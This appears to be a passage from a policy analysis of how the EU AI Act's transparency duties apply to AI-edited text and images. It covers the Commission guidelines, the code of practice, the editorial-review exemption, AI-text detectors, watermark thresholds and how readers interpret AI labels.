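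Both duties began on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking the systems' output, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). That transition has ended, and it never covered labels. Publishers don't have to go back and label deepfakes they made before August. But if a chatbot wrote an article in July and a magazine published it in September, the magazine had to label it unless an exemption applied. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

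The Act is brief, so most of the detail comes from the Commission's guidelines. In July the European Commission (2026) approved their content but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready. It has since adopted them, and they are available in 23 languages, according to its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

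Companies can also sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate for that purpose.

### When an AI edit needs a mark

Under the European Commission's guidelines, content that mixes human-made and AI-generated material counts as synthetic, however small the AI share. Adding human sentences to a chatbot's article therefore doesn't exempt it from the marking rule. But the toolmaker has the duty to mark what the tool produces, so an editor who later replaces half the words doesn't have to restore a watermark that the rewriting weakened.

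The Act makes two exceptions for edits. One covers standard editing, which means preparing existing content for publication, for example by correcting its grammar or format. The other covers AI systems that don't substantially alter their input or its meaning. For both, the Commission asks whether a change affected the content's "meaning, style or intent".

| Material | AI edits that need no mark | AI edits that need one |
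|---|---|---|
| Text | Correcting grammar, minor stylistic polishing, translating | Summarising, or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Photograph | Removing dust or red-eye, blurring a face, colouring a black-and-white picture | Replacing a face, or removing a person in a way that changes the meaning |
| Sound | Reducing noise, transcribing a conversation | Imitating a particular person's voice realistically |
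| Video | Rescaling, limited stabilisation, small changes of speed | Realistic footage of events that didn't happen |

The May 2026 consultation draft listed some of these examples as changes that required marking: AI translation, colourising, blurring faces and deleting backgrounds. The final guidelines, issued later that year, exempt all four.

A faithful translation doesn't mislead readers about the facts, so exempting it makes sense for a rule against deception. Translation is harder to classify as standard editing, which according to the guidelines "does not involve generating new content". A chatbot that translates an article generates every word of the new version, and an AI that colours an old photograph of a crowd has to add a colour to every flag without knowing the original. These edits fit better under the exception for changes that leave the meaning intact, if the translation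 is accurate and the colours don't change the photograph's meaning. Amazon, by contrast, counts AI translations as AI-generated.

Deleting backgrounds is the riskiest of the four, because removing the empty seats behind a politician could change what a photograph of a rally appears to show. The guidelines also require marking when AI removes objects or people in a way that changes the meaning, and that stricter example should presumably apply here.

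The reporter's restyled flood article probably needs a mark. The general definition refers to "meaning, style or intent", so a new style alone should be enough. The example of rewriting refers to "style, structure and meaning", so the article might not qualify under that wording, because the chatbot did not change its structure or meaning. But the general definition is probably the better guide, because the guidelines exempt only *minor* stylistic polishing and the chatbot reworded every sentence.

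The EU test handles small but important changes better than the US Copyright Office's test. If a chatbot alters the height of an embankment while correcting the grammar in a reporter's article, the Copyright Office would ignore the new figure. Under the EU guidelines, the edit affects the article's meaning, so the chatbot's maker should mark the result, although the watermark from a light proofread may be too weak to detect.

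The guidelines call for a "case-specific assessment" of whether an alteration is substantial, but a toolmaker with millions of users can't have a person check each edit and must rely on software to estimate the answer. Its safest course is to mark everything, since the exceptions remove the duty to mark but don't forbid marking. That would be harmless if nobody treated the marks as labels. If a platform did, a reporter who used a chatbot to correct some commas would have the article labelled as AI-made, just as Meta labelled photographers' retouched pictures "Made with AI".

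The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, exempts text under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) from watermarking, because watermarks are too unreliable in shorter passages. If a chatbot writes only fifty words of a column, they need no watermark, even if they contain its central argument. Pictures, PDFs and other files that can hold metadata need signed metadata as well as a watermark, and C2PA is one way to provide it.

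Toolmakers don't have to keep a full provenance record, so a mark can comply with the Act and show that AI was involved without showing whether the AI or the person worked on the content first. Amazon's rule depends on that order.

A few of the exclusions resemble Steam's current rule. Toolmakers don't have to mark source code. In film and game production they have to mark only the final output, so concept art that stays in the studio's workflow is exempt. Content that a game generates live and doesn't store may also go unmarked if marking isn't technically feasible and players know it's AI-made. Valve is stricter about live content and asks developers to disclose it on the store page.

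India has a similar exemption in amendments to its Information Technology rules that took effect on 20 February 2026. The amendments cover realistic synthetic audio and visual material but not text, so they wouldn't apply to either flood article. They exempt routine or good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression, provided it doesn't materially alter, distort or misrepresent the original's substance, context or meaning. That condition doesn't mention style, so an AI filter that gave a genuine video a new look might need a mark in the EU but not in India. The editor's motive is also relevant in India, because the exemption refers to good faith, but not under the Commission's test for a deepfake.

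### When an edited picture becomes a deepfake

A picture that needs a mark doesn't necessarily need a label. The Act defines a deepfake as a picture, recording or video that AI has generated or altered, that resembles existing people, things or events, and that someone would wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful".

The Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic picture of an invented flood victim can therefore be a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower can't. The maker's intent to deceive is irrelevant, but the likely audience matters, especially if it includes children or people who know little about AI.

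AI can change insignificant parts of a real picture without turning it into a deepfake. The guidelines give the examples of removing a passer-by, adjusting the lighting and correcting the colours. An advertisement can show a real car against an AI-generated background, as long as the picture doesn't mislead buyers about the car. But an AI picture that makes a product look better than it is counts as a deepfake. Reducing the noise in a radio broadcast doesn't create a deepfake, but cloning the voices of a podcast's presenters to discuss the news does.

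The same edit can have different results depending on where the picture appears. Removing a passer-by from a hotel advertisement is trivial, but a person removed from a news photograph of a demonstration might be the only police officer in view. According to the guidelines, substantial AI editing of the background in journalistic pictures may affect whether people see them as authentic and truthful.

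This test can distinguish removing a speck from replacing a face, which neither C2PA's source types nor Meta's category of "modified" content can do. But it requires judgment, and the first person to judge is the one who has to add the label. An advertiser who has removed something awkward from a picture has a reason to consider the edit insignificant.

### Removing the label by checking the text

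Under the Act, AI-generated text on a matter of public interest needs no label if it has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, and whoever holds it must be publicly identifiable.

The guidelines define public interest broadly, including local politics, public safety and the environment, so an article about a town's flood defences qualifies. The rule doesn't cover an AI-generated fantasy novel, and it probably wouldn't cover the horror novel *Shy Girl* either, even if AI wrote its first draft.

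Reviewers must know the subject and check the substance of the text, including its facts. Correcting the spelling isn't enough, and neither is having another AI system review the text. In the European Commission's examples, a newspaper can publish an AI summary without a label if its editor-in-chief has exercised control over it, and a civil protection agency can publish an AI safety warning without one if an official has approved it. The Commission also says that a website must label AI articles on EU policy that it posts without deliberate review, and that someone selling a self-published AI book on climate change must label it if no competent person has reviewed it. Amazon would ask the author of that book only for a private declaration.

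These conditions do not require the reviewer to change any words. The table shows how they apply to different versions of the flood article, assuming that the magazine takes editorial responsibility for all of them.

| How the magazine produced the article | Does it need an AI label? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot wrote it and nobody read it | Yes |
| A chatbot wrote it and an editor corrected the spelling | Yes |
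| A chatbot wrote it and an editor replaced half the sentences without checking the facts | Yes |
| A chatbot wrote it and an editor checked the substance and changed nothing | No |
| As above, but a chatbot then rewrote the approved version | Yes |
| A reporter wrote it, a chatbot restyled it and nobody reviewed the result | Probably |
| A reporter wrote it, a chatbot restyled it and an editor checked the substance of the result | No |

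The fifth version needs a label because any substantive AI change after approval cancels the exemption. A final software spellcheck shouldn't cancel it. If the editor reviewed the new version as carefully as the first, the exemption should presumably apply again.

The third and fourth versions show how unusual this test is. An editor who spends a day rewriting a chatbot's sentences still has to label the article, while one who spends the day checking its claims with engineers doesn't. EU customs law does the opposite, ignoring inspection and quality control when determining a product's origin. The difference makes sense if the label is meant to prevent deception rather than certify origin. A reader who relies on the stated height of the embankment is better off with a machine text that has been checked than with one that a person has reworded but not checked.

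The exemption for editorial responsibility makes much less sense for the other purposes of a label. A subscriber who pays for a reporter's prose would not learn whether a reporter wrote it. A newspaper could replace all its reporters with a chatbot without labelling any articles, provided its editors checked each one. The toolmaker's watermark might survive in the text, but few readers would look for it.

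The exemption may apply even when the editor doesn't know that AI was involved. If a freelancer submits a chatbot's article as their own work and the magazine checks it as thoroughly as any other, the article has had the required review, so readers probably wouldn't be entitled to a label.

The guidelines say that an AI-supported translation checked by a person can qualify for the editorial exemption. If such a translation needs the exemption, an unchecked translation of a news article may need a label, even though the company that made the translation tool doesn't have to mark it.

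### Why checking doesn't help with deepfakes

If the magazine illustrates its flood article with an AI-generated photograph of water pouring over the embankment, it must label the picture, even if its editors check it against witness accounts and take full legal responsibility for it.

They would have to do so even if the flood had looked exactly like that. The Commission distinguishes truthfulness, which concerns the facts, from authenticity, which concerns whether content is what it purports to be, including how it was made. An accurate reconstruction is truthful, but it still falsely appears authentic if people would take it for a real photograph.

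Films, satire and other evidently creative works have a lighter labelling duty. A film with a digitally de-aged actor still needs a notice, but the distributor can put it somewhere that doesn't spoil the film. Bontcheva and colleagues suggest the credits, the accompanying description or, for cinemas and exhibitions, the entrance ticket. If a deepfake is meant to be both creative and informative, the ordinary rule applies.

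There is a good argument for treating pictures and text differently. People rely on an article mainly for its claims, which an editor can check after the text is written. But they often rely on a photograph because a camera was at the scene, and checking an AI-generated image afterwards can't make it a record of that scene.

But articles also depend on someone having been at the scene. A description of cracks in the embankment suggests that the writer saw them, just as a quotation suggests an interview. A careful editor would remove an invented quotation but could leave in an accurate description. Readers would then assume that the magazine had sent someone, and they would be as wrong about that as the people who took the picture for a photograph.

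The difference between the rules for pictures and text is hardest to defend where people have done a lot of editing. A designer who spends a month repainting an AI picture of a market square has to label it if it still looks like a photograph of a real place. The designer can avoid the label only by changing the picture so much that nobody would think it real, for example by turning it into a cartoon. An editor can avoid the label on an AI article about the same square by checking it for an hour.

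### The two categories that the code dropped

In December 2025, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues proposed in *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that labels distinguish "fully AI-generated" content from "AI-assisted" content. The labels would have shown readers roughly how much AI had contributed.

Fully AI-generated content contained no authentic human-authored material. AI-assisted content mixed human and AI work, and the AI had to have affected something important, such as the meaning, factual accuracy or emotional tone of a picture, or the substance of a text. Examples included removing objects, replacing voices and rewriting a person's text. Subtler examples were a beauty filter that changed someone's apparent age and noise removal that made an interviewee seem to be somewhere else.

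Both flood articles would have counted as AI-assisted under these categories, the restyled article because a chatbot rewrote a person's text, and the rewritten draft because it mixed a chatbot's sentences with an editor's. The name was also unfortunate because Amazon uses "AI-assisted" for books that need no disclosure. A non-fiction author could have had to print that label on a book without having to tell Amazon that they had used AI.

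The second draft, published in March 2026, left out the categories. The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) presents that draft as simpler, more flexible and less burdensome for companies. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) agrees that sorting content into two groups would have been a significant continuing burden. The commentary *What Counts as AI-Generated?* instead attributes the omission to the Commission trying and failing to define the scheme's most important boundary.

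The law alone may explain the change. Article 50(4) requires people to disclose that content is "artificially generated or manipulated", but not which of the two or to what extent. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they made any elements that went beyond the Act voluntary. A compulsory two-way classification seems to be one of these. The critics still have a point, because nobody who wanted to keep the categories had shown how to classify a work that passed back and forth between a person and a chatbot.

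### Three icons and a missing description

The final code of June 2026 brought back part of the distinction as an option. Its first annex has three free icons. The one marked "AI" and "GENERATED" is for fully AI-generated deepfakes or text, and the one marked "AI" and "MODIFIED" is for content that AI has manipulated or partially modified. The third is marked only "AI", and a publisher can add its own wording or a clickable layer with more detail.

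Bontcheva and colleagues report that tests in several member states led to this design. People noticed all the icons, but found those with a clear word such as "modified" easier to notice and understand. (How people interpret such words is a separate question, covered in "What people take an AI label to mean".)

The plain icon, with wording such as "AI image, repainted by hand", is the best choice for the repainted market square, because neither of the icons with a word describes AI content that a person has edited heavily. "GENERATED" is for fully AI-generated work, which the picture no longer is. "MODIFIED" is for work that AI has changed, but here a person changed the AI's work. Viewers who saw "AI MODIFIED" would probably think the picture began as a real photograph, which is a worse mistake than overlooking the designer's work.

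The gap matters more for pictures than for text. An editor who rewrites half of a chatbot's article will usually also check its facts, in which case it needs no label. "MODIFIED" would fit the restyled article well if nobody had reviewed it.

Publishers can use their own equivalent label instead of the icons, and in a mixed text they can label only the AI part. The code also encourages them to explain what the AI changed, for instance that it altered a face. A task force will work on a clickable icon that gives such details, and C2PA's records of edited regions could supply similar information. All of this is voluntary, so a publisher that labels both a retouched news photograph and an invented one simply "AI" complies with the code.

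### Nominal review and rewriting called "polishing"

The easiest way to abuse the editorial exemption is to claim a review that hardly happened. Someone glances at each article, and the publisher puts a company's name at the bottom of the website and removes the labels. The guidelines expressly exclude "cursory editorial approval", so such a publisher would be breaking the law. But this is hard to prove, because a cursory review and a careful one that finds no mistakes can leave exactly the same text.

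The first draft of the code dealt with this better than the final version, because it would have required publishers to record the date of each review and a reference to the approved version. Cooley reports that the second draft dropped this requirement. Under the final code, publishers that aren't media companies need a policy that names who is responsible and outlines the staff and procedures they use, but they don't have to document individual reviews. Media companies that already follow editorial standards can rely on their existing procedures.

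Recording a date and a file name would have revealed little about a newspaper's sources, and it would have helped show whether a chatbot had changed an article after approval, which is otherwise very hard for an outsider to discover. It is still reasonable to protect newsrooms from paperwork, and regulators who could demand a log of every editorial decision might threaten press freedom.

The staffing outline may be the most useful evidence left. If a website publishes 300 AI articles a day and has two editors who each work eight hours, they have 960 minutes in total, or 3.2 minutes per article. Nobody can check the facts of an ordinary news article in that time. This calculation wouldn't identify a publisher that reviews most articles properly and skips the rest, but it should identify sites that publish large amounts of text no editor has read, which the exemption was never meant to cover.

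Legal responsibility gives publishers another reason to be careful, since a named organisation has to answer for mistakes. It has less effect on publishers with little reputation or few assets to lose, such as a new company set up to collect advertising revenue.

Calling a rewrite "polishing" is a subtler way to avoid the rules, and both toolmakers and publishers have a reason to try it. A company could market a rewriting tool as a proofreader and leave its output unmarked, which would attract customers who don't want detectable text. A magazine could describe changes a chatbot made after approval as a final polish, so that the exemption still seemed to apply. The name makes no legal difference, because the test in the guidelines is whether the meaning, style or intent changed. Comparing the versions before and after the edit would settle most disputes, but neither the guidelines nor the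 code requires anyone to keep both.

A chatbot's small edits can also add up. Fifty minor changes might each barely affect the style of a reporter's article but together leave hardly any of its original sentences intact. The customs rule that minimal operations never add up to a large one works well against a person's token edits to a chatbot's draft. But if the rule also applied to a chatbot's edits, an article that AI had completely rewritten could go unmarked. An authority would do better to compare the finished article with the reporter's original, however many steps the chatbot took.

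## Whether the AI share of an edited work can be measured

An authority with both the reporter's original article on flood defences and the chatbot's restyled version could compare them and count the changes. A regulator or platform usually has only the finished work, so it has to estimate the changes from the wording or look for a watermark.

### Counting changed words

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, convert it into a ratio between 0 and 1:

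edit ratio = changed words ÷ words in the longer version

Suppose the reporter's 2,000-word article includes the lines, "Engineers inspected the embankment in March. They found it safe." If a chatbot changes "safe" to "unsafe", it reverses the finding, but the edit ratio is only 0.05%. If the chatbot instead replaces fifty words with synonyms, such as "examined" for "inspected", the ratio is fifty times as high, at 2.5%, even though readers learn the same things.

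The ratio also depends on whether it counts words or characters. In the sentence "They found it unsafe", the chatbot has changed one word in four, or 25%, but only two characters in 21, or about 10%. Moving text distorts the ratio more, because the formula treats moved words as deleted and reinserted. If an editor swaps the two halves of an article, the ratio can be almost as high as for a complete rewrite. Counting changed pixels is also misleading, since brightening a photograph changes nearly all of them, while removing the only police officer from a crowd changes very few.

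Edit distance is also a doubtful measure of human effort. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) had 18 writers edit 1,057 AI-generated paragraphs and used the edit distance in characters as the "amount of editing work". The writers tended to change less when the draft was better (a correlation of −0.31), so a rule based on this measure would give an editor more credit for repairing a bad draft than for improving a good one. An editor who spent a day checking a chatbot's claims and found no mistakes would get no credit, even though the EU's AI Act would let a magazine drop the label.

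Two people who apply the same formula to the same two files will get the same answer. This is a great advantage over most of the customs tests, which can give different people different answers.

### Counting information

Xie and co-authors (2026) propose measuring the human share of an AI-assisted text by its information. Information here means surprise, in bits. A word that a language model could easily have predicted carries few bits, and an unexpected word carries many. The measure takes the information that the person's input and the finished output share, and divides it by all the information in the output:

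human share = (bits in the output − bits in the output given the human input) ÷ bits in the output

Suppose a text contains 1,000 bits of information, as measured by a language model given no background. When the model is also given what the person supplied, the figure falls to 700 bits because some of the text becomes predictable. The person's input accounts for the other 300 bits, so the human share is 30%.

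This measure suits the restyled article better than edit distance does. The chatbot reworded every sentence, so the edit ratio would be high. But anyone who has read the reporter's version could predict the names, the quotations and the order of the argument, and the formula counts all of these toward the human share. An article that a chatbot wrote from a one-line prompt would get a human share close to zero. The measure also doesn't need the prices that made value share useless for edited text.

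The formula still doesn't account for which information matters. If a chatbot changes the embankment's height from three metres to four, the new digit carries about 3.3 bits if all ten digits were equally likely, or a third of one percent of a 1,000-bit text. A typing error, though, is very surprising, so the formula counts it as a large contribution by whoever made it. The result also depends on which language model estimates the probabilities, so a legal test would have to name one.

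The formula covers only what a person gives the AI before it produces the text, not later edits. The editor who rewrote half of the chatbot's article would get almost no credit if they had supplied only a short prompt. One could adapt the formula by measuring how much more predictable the finished article becomes once the model has read the AI draft. If the article contains 10,000 bits on its own and 6,000 given the draft, the draft accounts for 4,000 bits, so the AI's share is 40%. This would require the draft, just as the original formula requires the prompt.

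Whoever made the work usually holds both and can choose what to show. A detailed prompt would raise the human share considerably, and readers could not tell from the finished text whether its author wrote the prompt before or after the article.

### Estimating the edits from the finished text

Some detectors try to estimate how much AI has edited a text without seeing any earlier version. The best known is EditLens, from the detection company Pangram and two universities (Thai, Emi and colleagues, *EditLens*, 2025).

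The EditLens paper distinguishes two kinds of mixed text. If a person writes one paragraph and a chatbot writes the next, every word has a single author, and a detector can look for the boundary. If a chatbot paraphrases the person's paragraph, both have contributed to every sentence, so there is no separate AI part to find. The EditLens detector is for this second kind, and scores the whole text from 0 for human writing to 1 for fully AI-generated text.

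To train EditLens, Thai and colleagues collected reviews, stories, news and educational articles that people had written before 2022. They had three AI models generate similar texts from scratch and edit the human ones using 303 different instructions. The training set contained about 60,000 texts. For each edited text, they calculated how far its meaning or phrasing had moved from the original, and trained EditLens to predict that distance from the edited version alone. Three people experienced in reading AI text also judged which of two edited versions AI had changed more. Their agreement with the calculated distances was moderate, at 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

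EditLens correctly classified 90.2% of new texts as "human", "AI-edited" or "AI-generated", compared with 74.7% for GPTZero, a commercial rival, and 73.0% for Pangram's own earlier detector. EditLens was slightly less accurate on emails and on text from an AI model, both of which were absent from its training data.

This training mostly fits the restyled flood article, which a person wrote and AI edited. For the rewritten draft, the score would have to fall when a human edits AI text. It did in 88.9% of a collection of AI texts that experts had edited, by 0.33 on average. On the same collection, two versions of MixDetect, Bao and colleagues' word-by-word detector, gave lower scores after editing in 66.5% and 70.4% of cases, with average drops of only 0.07 and 0.17. On another collection, edited by professional writers, the better version's score fell in 96.8% of cases.

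EditLens and MixDetect both use a scale from 0 to 1, but the same experts' editing lowered the EditLens score two to five times as much as the MixDetect score. A law that required a label for scores above 0.5 would therefore have to specify the detector, and probably the version.

MixDetect does at least distinguish AI editing from ordinary revision. The average score stayed at 0.011 when people revised their own essays but rose to 0.594 when AI edited the same essays. The AI version scored higher than both human versions in all 86 cases.

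Neither detector is much use for finding deletions. MixDetect scores the words in the finished text, so deleted words get no score. One of the two distances used to train EditLens doesn't count deletions. If a chatbot removed the only paragraph that cast doubt on the embankment, these measures could miss the most important edit in the article.

A middle score also doesn't show whether a person or AI wrote the first draft. An article that a person wrote and AI restyled could score 0.6, and so could an AI draft that a person partly rewrote. Li and colleagues built a detector to separate the creator's role from the editor's. It beat 12 other methods at distinguishing the four combinations of human or AI creator and human or AI editor, with few false alarms.

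### What other researchers found

Thai and colleagues have an interest in the result, since Pangram sells AI detection. Shan and colleagues, at Boston University, tested two smaller versions of EditLens on a collection that included 273,420 AI-edited texts. Given a random human text and a random AI-edited text, the better version scored the edited one higher about 97% of the time. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, it caught 91% of the edited ones.

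The better version of EditLens was much worse at distinguishing AI-edited text from fully AI-generated text. It ranked such pairs correctly 85% of the time and the other version 71%, where guessing would get 50%. A simple statistical method based on 14 features, such as vocabulary variety, got 98% on this task but only 80% on the first. Averaging its scores with those of the better EditLens gave 99% on this task and 94% on the first. So the finished text does contain evidence of whether AI edited or generated it, but a detector has to use the right features. Shan and colleagues edited only human texts, so their results don't show whether the same is true of an AI draft that a person rewrote.

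Detectors make very few mistakes on text written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 texts written by people before 2022 and 200 new ones written by AI, and neither detector made an error. However, 200 human texts are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of about 1.5%.

A rule that covers mixed works needs a "mixed" label, which is the label detectors are worst at giving. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked the same two detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Very few of these essays got an "AI" label, but Pangram's false alarm rate was much higher when "mixed" labels were also counted. GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the count included both "mixed" labels and less confident results.

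The test most relevant to the restyled article comes from the University of Notre Dame. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI model produce new versions of abstracts from academic papers. The table shows how many of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 each detector flagged.

| Version of the abstract | Pangram 3.2 | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
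| The original | 0% | 0% |
| AI improved the prose of the original | 64% | 38% |
| AI wrote a new abstract from the article | 97% | 84% |
| AI versions after a commercial tool disguised them | 1.5% | 4% |

Which results in the second row are errors depends on the labelling rule. The instructions were to make the prose better and more human-sounding, which goes well beyond correcting commas. If the question is "Any AI?", the flags are correct and the unflagged abstracts are mistakes. Under Amazon's rule, every flag is a false alarm because AI only refined what a person had written. The detector can't settle which rule applies because it can only find AI's effect on the wording. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) makes a related criticism of detection research, that datasets define AI-generated text differently, sometimes only implicitly. An accuracy of 90% therefore applies only to the definition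 used to measure it.

The result in the last row is a serious problem for any rule that relies on detectors, because an honest author who has AI improve their prose is far more likely to be flagged than someone who has AI write the whole abstract and then pays to disguise it.

Pangram's results also vary by field: among original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, it flagged 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Some of these writers had probably used AI, so the flags aren't all mistakes, and theologians may use it more than chemists. But scores also rose with the share of long words and academic vocabulary, which suggests that some writers are more likely to be wrongly flagged because of their style.

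### Why a watermark becomes an accidental threshold

A watermark test looks for a pattern that the AI company deliberately put in the output, rather than relying on style. But it also produces a score, and someone has to decide how high that score must be for the watermark to count as detected.

Suppose a simple watermark secretly marks half of the possible words at each step, and the AI favours the marked ones. In text without the watermark, about 50% of the words will be marked by chance. In the AI's text, 70% are. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance:

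score = (marked words − half of all words) ÷ (0.5 × √all words)

A 400-word text from this AI has 280 marked words, against 200 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 0.5 × √400, or 10, so the text scores 8 standard deviations above chance. If an editor then replaces half of the words, the 200 remaining AI words include 140 marked ones, and the 200 human words include about 100. The total falls to 240 and the score to 4.

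Requiring a score of 4 seems a sensible precaution, since only roughly one unwatermarked text in 30,000 will reach it by chance. The half-rewritten text scores right around 4, so chance will decide whether it reaches the threshold. The tester chose the threshold to limit false alarms, but it also sets a limit of 50% AI words for a text of this length, without anyone having to decide that a text stops being AI-made at half.

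The limit changes with the length of the text, because longer texts provide more evidence.

| Length of text | AI words needed for a score of 4 |
|---|---|
| 100 words | 100% |
| 400 words | 50% |
| 2,000 words | 22% |
| 10,000 words | 10% |
| 80,000 words | 3.5% |

A novel could therefore fail because of one AI-written chapter, while a short news item that is 40% AI would usually pass. Testing the novel one chapter at a time would give a different answer. This is the same part-or-whole problem as in the flashlight case. At 2,000 words, the half-rewritten flood article would score about 9 and clearly count as marked.

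Real watermarks are more complicated than this. Claude's watermark uses the few preceding words to determine each word choice, so changing one word can also spoil the evidence in the words just after it. The score therefore depends on where the edits fall as well as how many there are.

### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic explained its text watermark on 14 August 2026. The watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and belongs to a family of methods that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Anthropic says it adopted the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, but applies it worldwide because the company has no durable way to limit it by region. The watermark contains nothing that identifies the user.

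The company says the watermark has no practical effect on the quality of Claude's writing. It cites a Google DeepMind test in which users of Gemini, Google's chatbot, rated watermarked and unwatermarked answers about equally.

The watermark depends on there being a choice of words, and there is none after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called *Principia*", where only "Mathematica" is right. Factual passages and computer code therefore contain less of the watermark. An article full of heights, dates and officials' names would be harder to detect as AI-written than a short story of the same length, even if Claude had written every word of both.

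Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), published two days before Anthropic's explanation, lists proofreading among the uses that may lead to a watermark being detected. Anthropic expects a light proofread to leave little or no watermark. Both can be true, because a few changes per page add up over a book. But most corrections leave Claude little choice of words, so even a long manuscript might contain too little of the watermark to detect.

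When Anthropic made the announcement, it was still working out how to let outsiders check for the watermark. According to its help page, the detector is now in private preview for regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some other organisations, so ordinary readers and small publishers can't yet use it. The watermark also can't be used to identify text from other companies' models, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI's watermarking focused mainly on images and audio.

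### Which measures need the work's history

Edit distance and the information measure both need an earlier version or the person's input. A detector needs only the finished text, and a watermark test needs the finished text and the company's key.

| Measure | What the tester needs | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | The versions before and after | Whether the changes mattered |
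| Information measure | The person's input, the output and a language model | Edits made after generation, without an adaptation |
| EditLens or MixDetect | The finished text | Who wrote the first version |
| Watermark test | The finished text and the key | Whether AI wrote the text or heavily edited it |

The first two are better evidence of what happened, provided the history is genuine. Signed edit histories, when they exist, could help confirm that. The other two work without the author's cooperation, but they can only indicate where the words came from.

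### What error rate a legal duty could tolerate

The harm from false alarms depends partly on how common AI text is. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of the web pages they could sample in August 2026 contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. (The 74% mentioned earlier was for newly published pages.) The table shows what proportion of a detector's flags would be wrong if it caught 91% of AI-generated or AI-edited texts, as EditLens did in the Boston test.

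| Human texts wrongly flagged | If 24% of texts involve AI | If 5% of texts involve AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% of flags are wrong | 51% of flags are wrong |
| 1% | 3% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2% |

No legal duty should depend on a test with a 5% false alarm rate, because a publisher whose authors rarely used AI would accuse more innocent authors than guilty ones.

Detectors do better than that on some kinds of human text. In the Notre Dame test, neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 306 original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Ordinary web pages seem to be harder. Visokay and colleagues ran a public Pangram model on web pages, and even before late 2022 the share it flagged as AI was well above their corrected estimate, partly because of false alarms. The model also raised fewer false alarms than Binoculars, another detector, did on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites, so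 a single error rate for all publishers would be misleading. In a test on languages other than English, Binoculars caught only about 15% of AI texts, which would be a serious weakness in the EU.

The acceptable rate of false alarms should depend on what happens after a flag. If an authority scanned a million human-written articles a year, a rate of 0.01% would produce about 100 wrong flags, and 1% would produce 10,000. Asking 100 publishers for their drafts seems reasonable, but fining 100 innocent publishers does not, so even the lower rate is acceptable only for starting an inquiry. For an automatic label that the author could quickly remove, a rate between the two might be acceptable, perhaps 0.1%.

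These rates also cover only text that AI never touched. Most threshold tests exempt some AI editing, such as spelling corrections, so the relevant false alarm is a flag on exempt work. The Notre Dame results suggest that such flags could occur much more often than once in 10,000 texts, at least under a rule as generous as Amazon's. Before a detector could enforce such a rule, someone would have to test it on texts with only permitted edits. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 such texts without a single false alarm.

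The EU's rule for published text depends on whether a human reviewed it. Even a perfect detector of AI wording wouldn't be enough to enforce that rule, because an editor's review that finds no mistakes leaves the text unchanged. A detector could at most give an authority a reason to ask who reviewed the text. Bao and colleagues say their own detector should not be the sole basis for high-stakes decisions about authorship.

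## What people take an AI label to mean

A rule can classify an edited work correctly and still mislead readers, who see the label but not the definition behind it. If a magazine puts "AI-generated" on the reporter's restyled article, some readers may conclude that no reporter was involved.

### Whether "AI-generated" means that AI did everything

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested AI labels on about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain. Each person saw ten headlines laid out like Facebook posts and rated, from 1 to 6, how accurate each headline was and how likely they were to share it. One group saw no labels. Four groups saw "Text generated by Artificial Intelligence" on the AI-written headlines, and three of those groups had first read a definition of the label.

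| What people were told the label meant | Closest flood article | Effect of the label on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | −0.10 |
| A journalist wrote the article and AI improved its clarity and style | The restyled article | None detectable |
| A journalist chose the topic and sources, and AI wrote a first draft | The rewritten draft | None detectable |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | A chatbot's article that nobody edited | −0.08 |

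People who saw an AI label without a definition reacted much like people who had been told that AI did everything. Altay and Gilardi conclude that readers assume full automation when the label isn't defined.

Their direct question about what the label usually means gives weaker support. People agreed most that it means AI wrote the whole article (5.11 on a 7-point scale), but they agreed nearly as much (4.77) that it means other uses, such as writing a first draft. On average, they doubted that it means AI chose the topic. Many readers may find the label ambiguous and treat full authorship as the most likely meaning. Among Americans, only the mildest definition of the label produced ratings clearly different from those given without a definition.

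On either reading, a bare label would put both flood articles at a disadvantage that a one-sentence explanation might prevent. Helberger and colleagues also warn that a generic label does not distinguish light editing from full generation, so it can mislead people about how AI was used.

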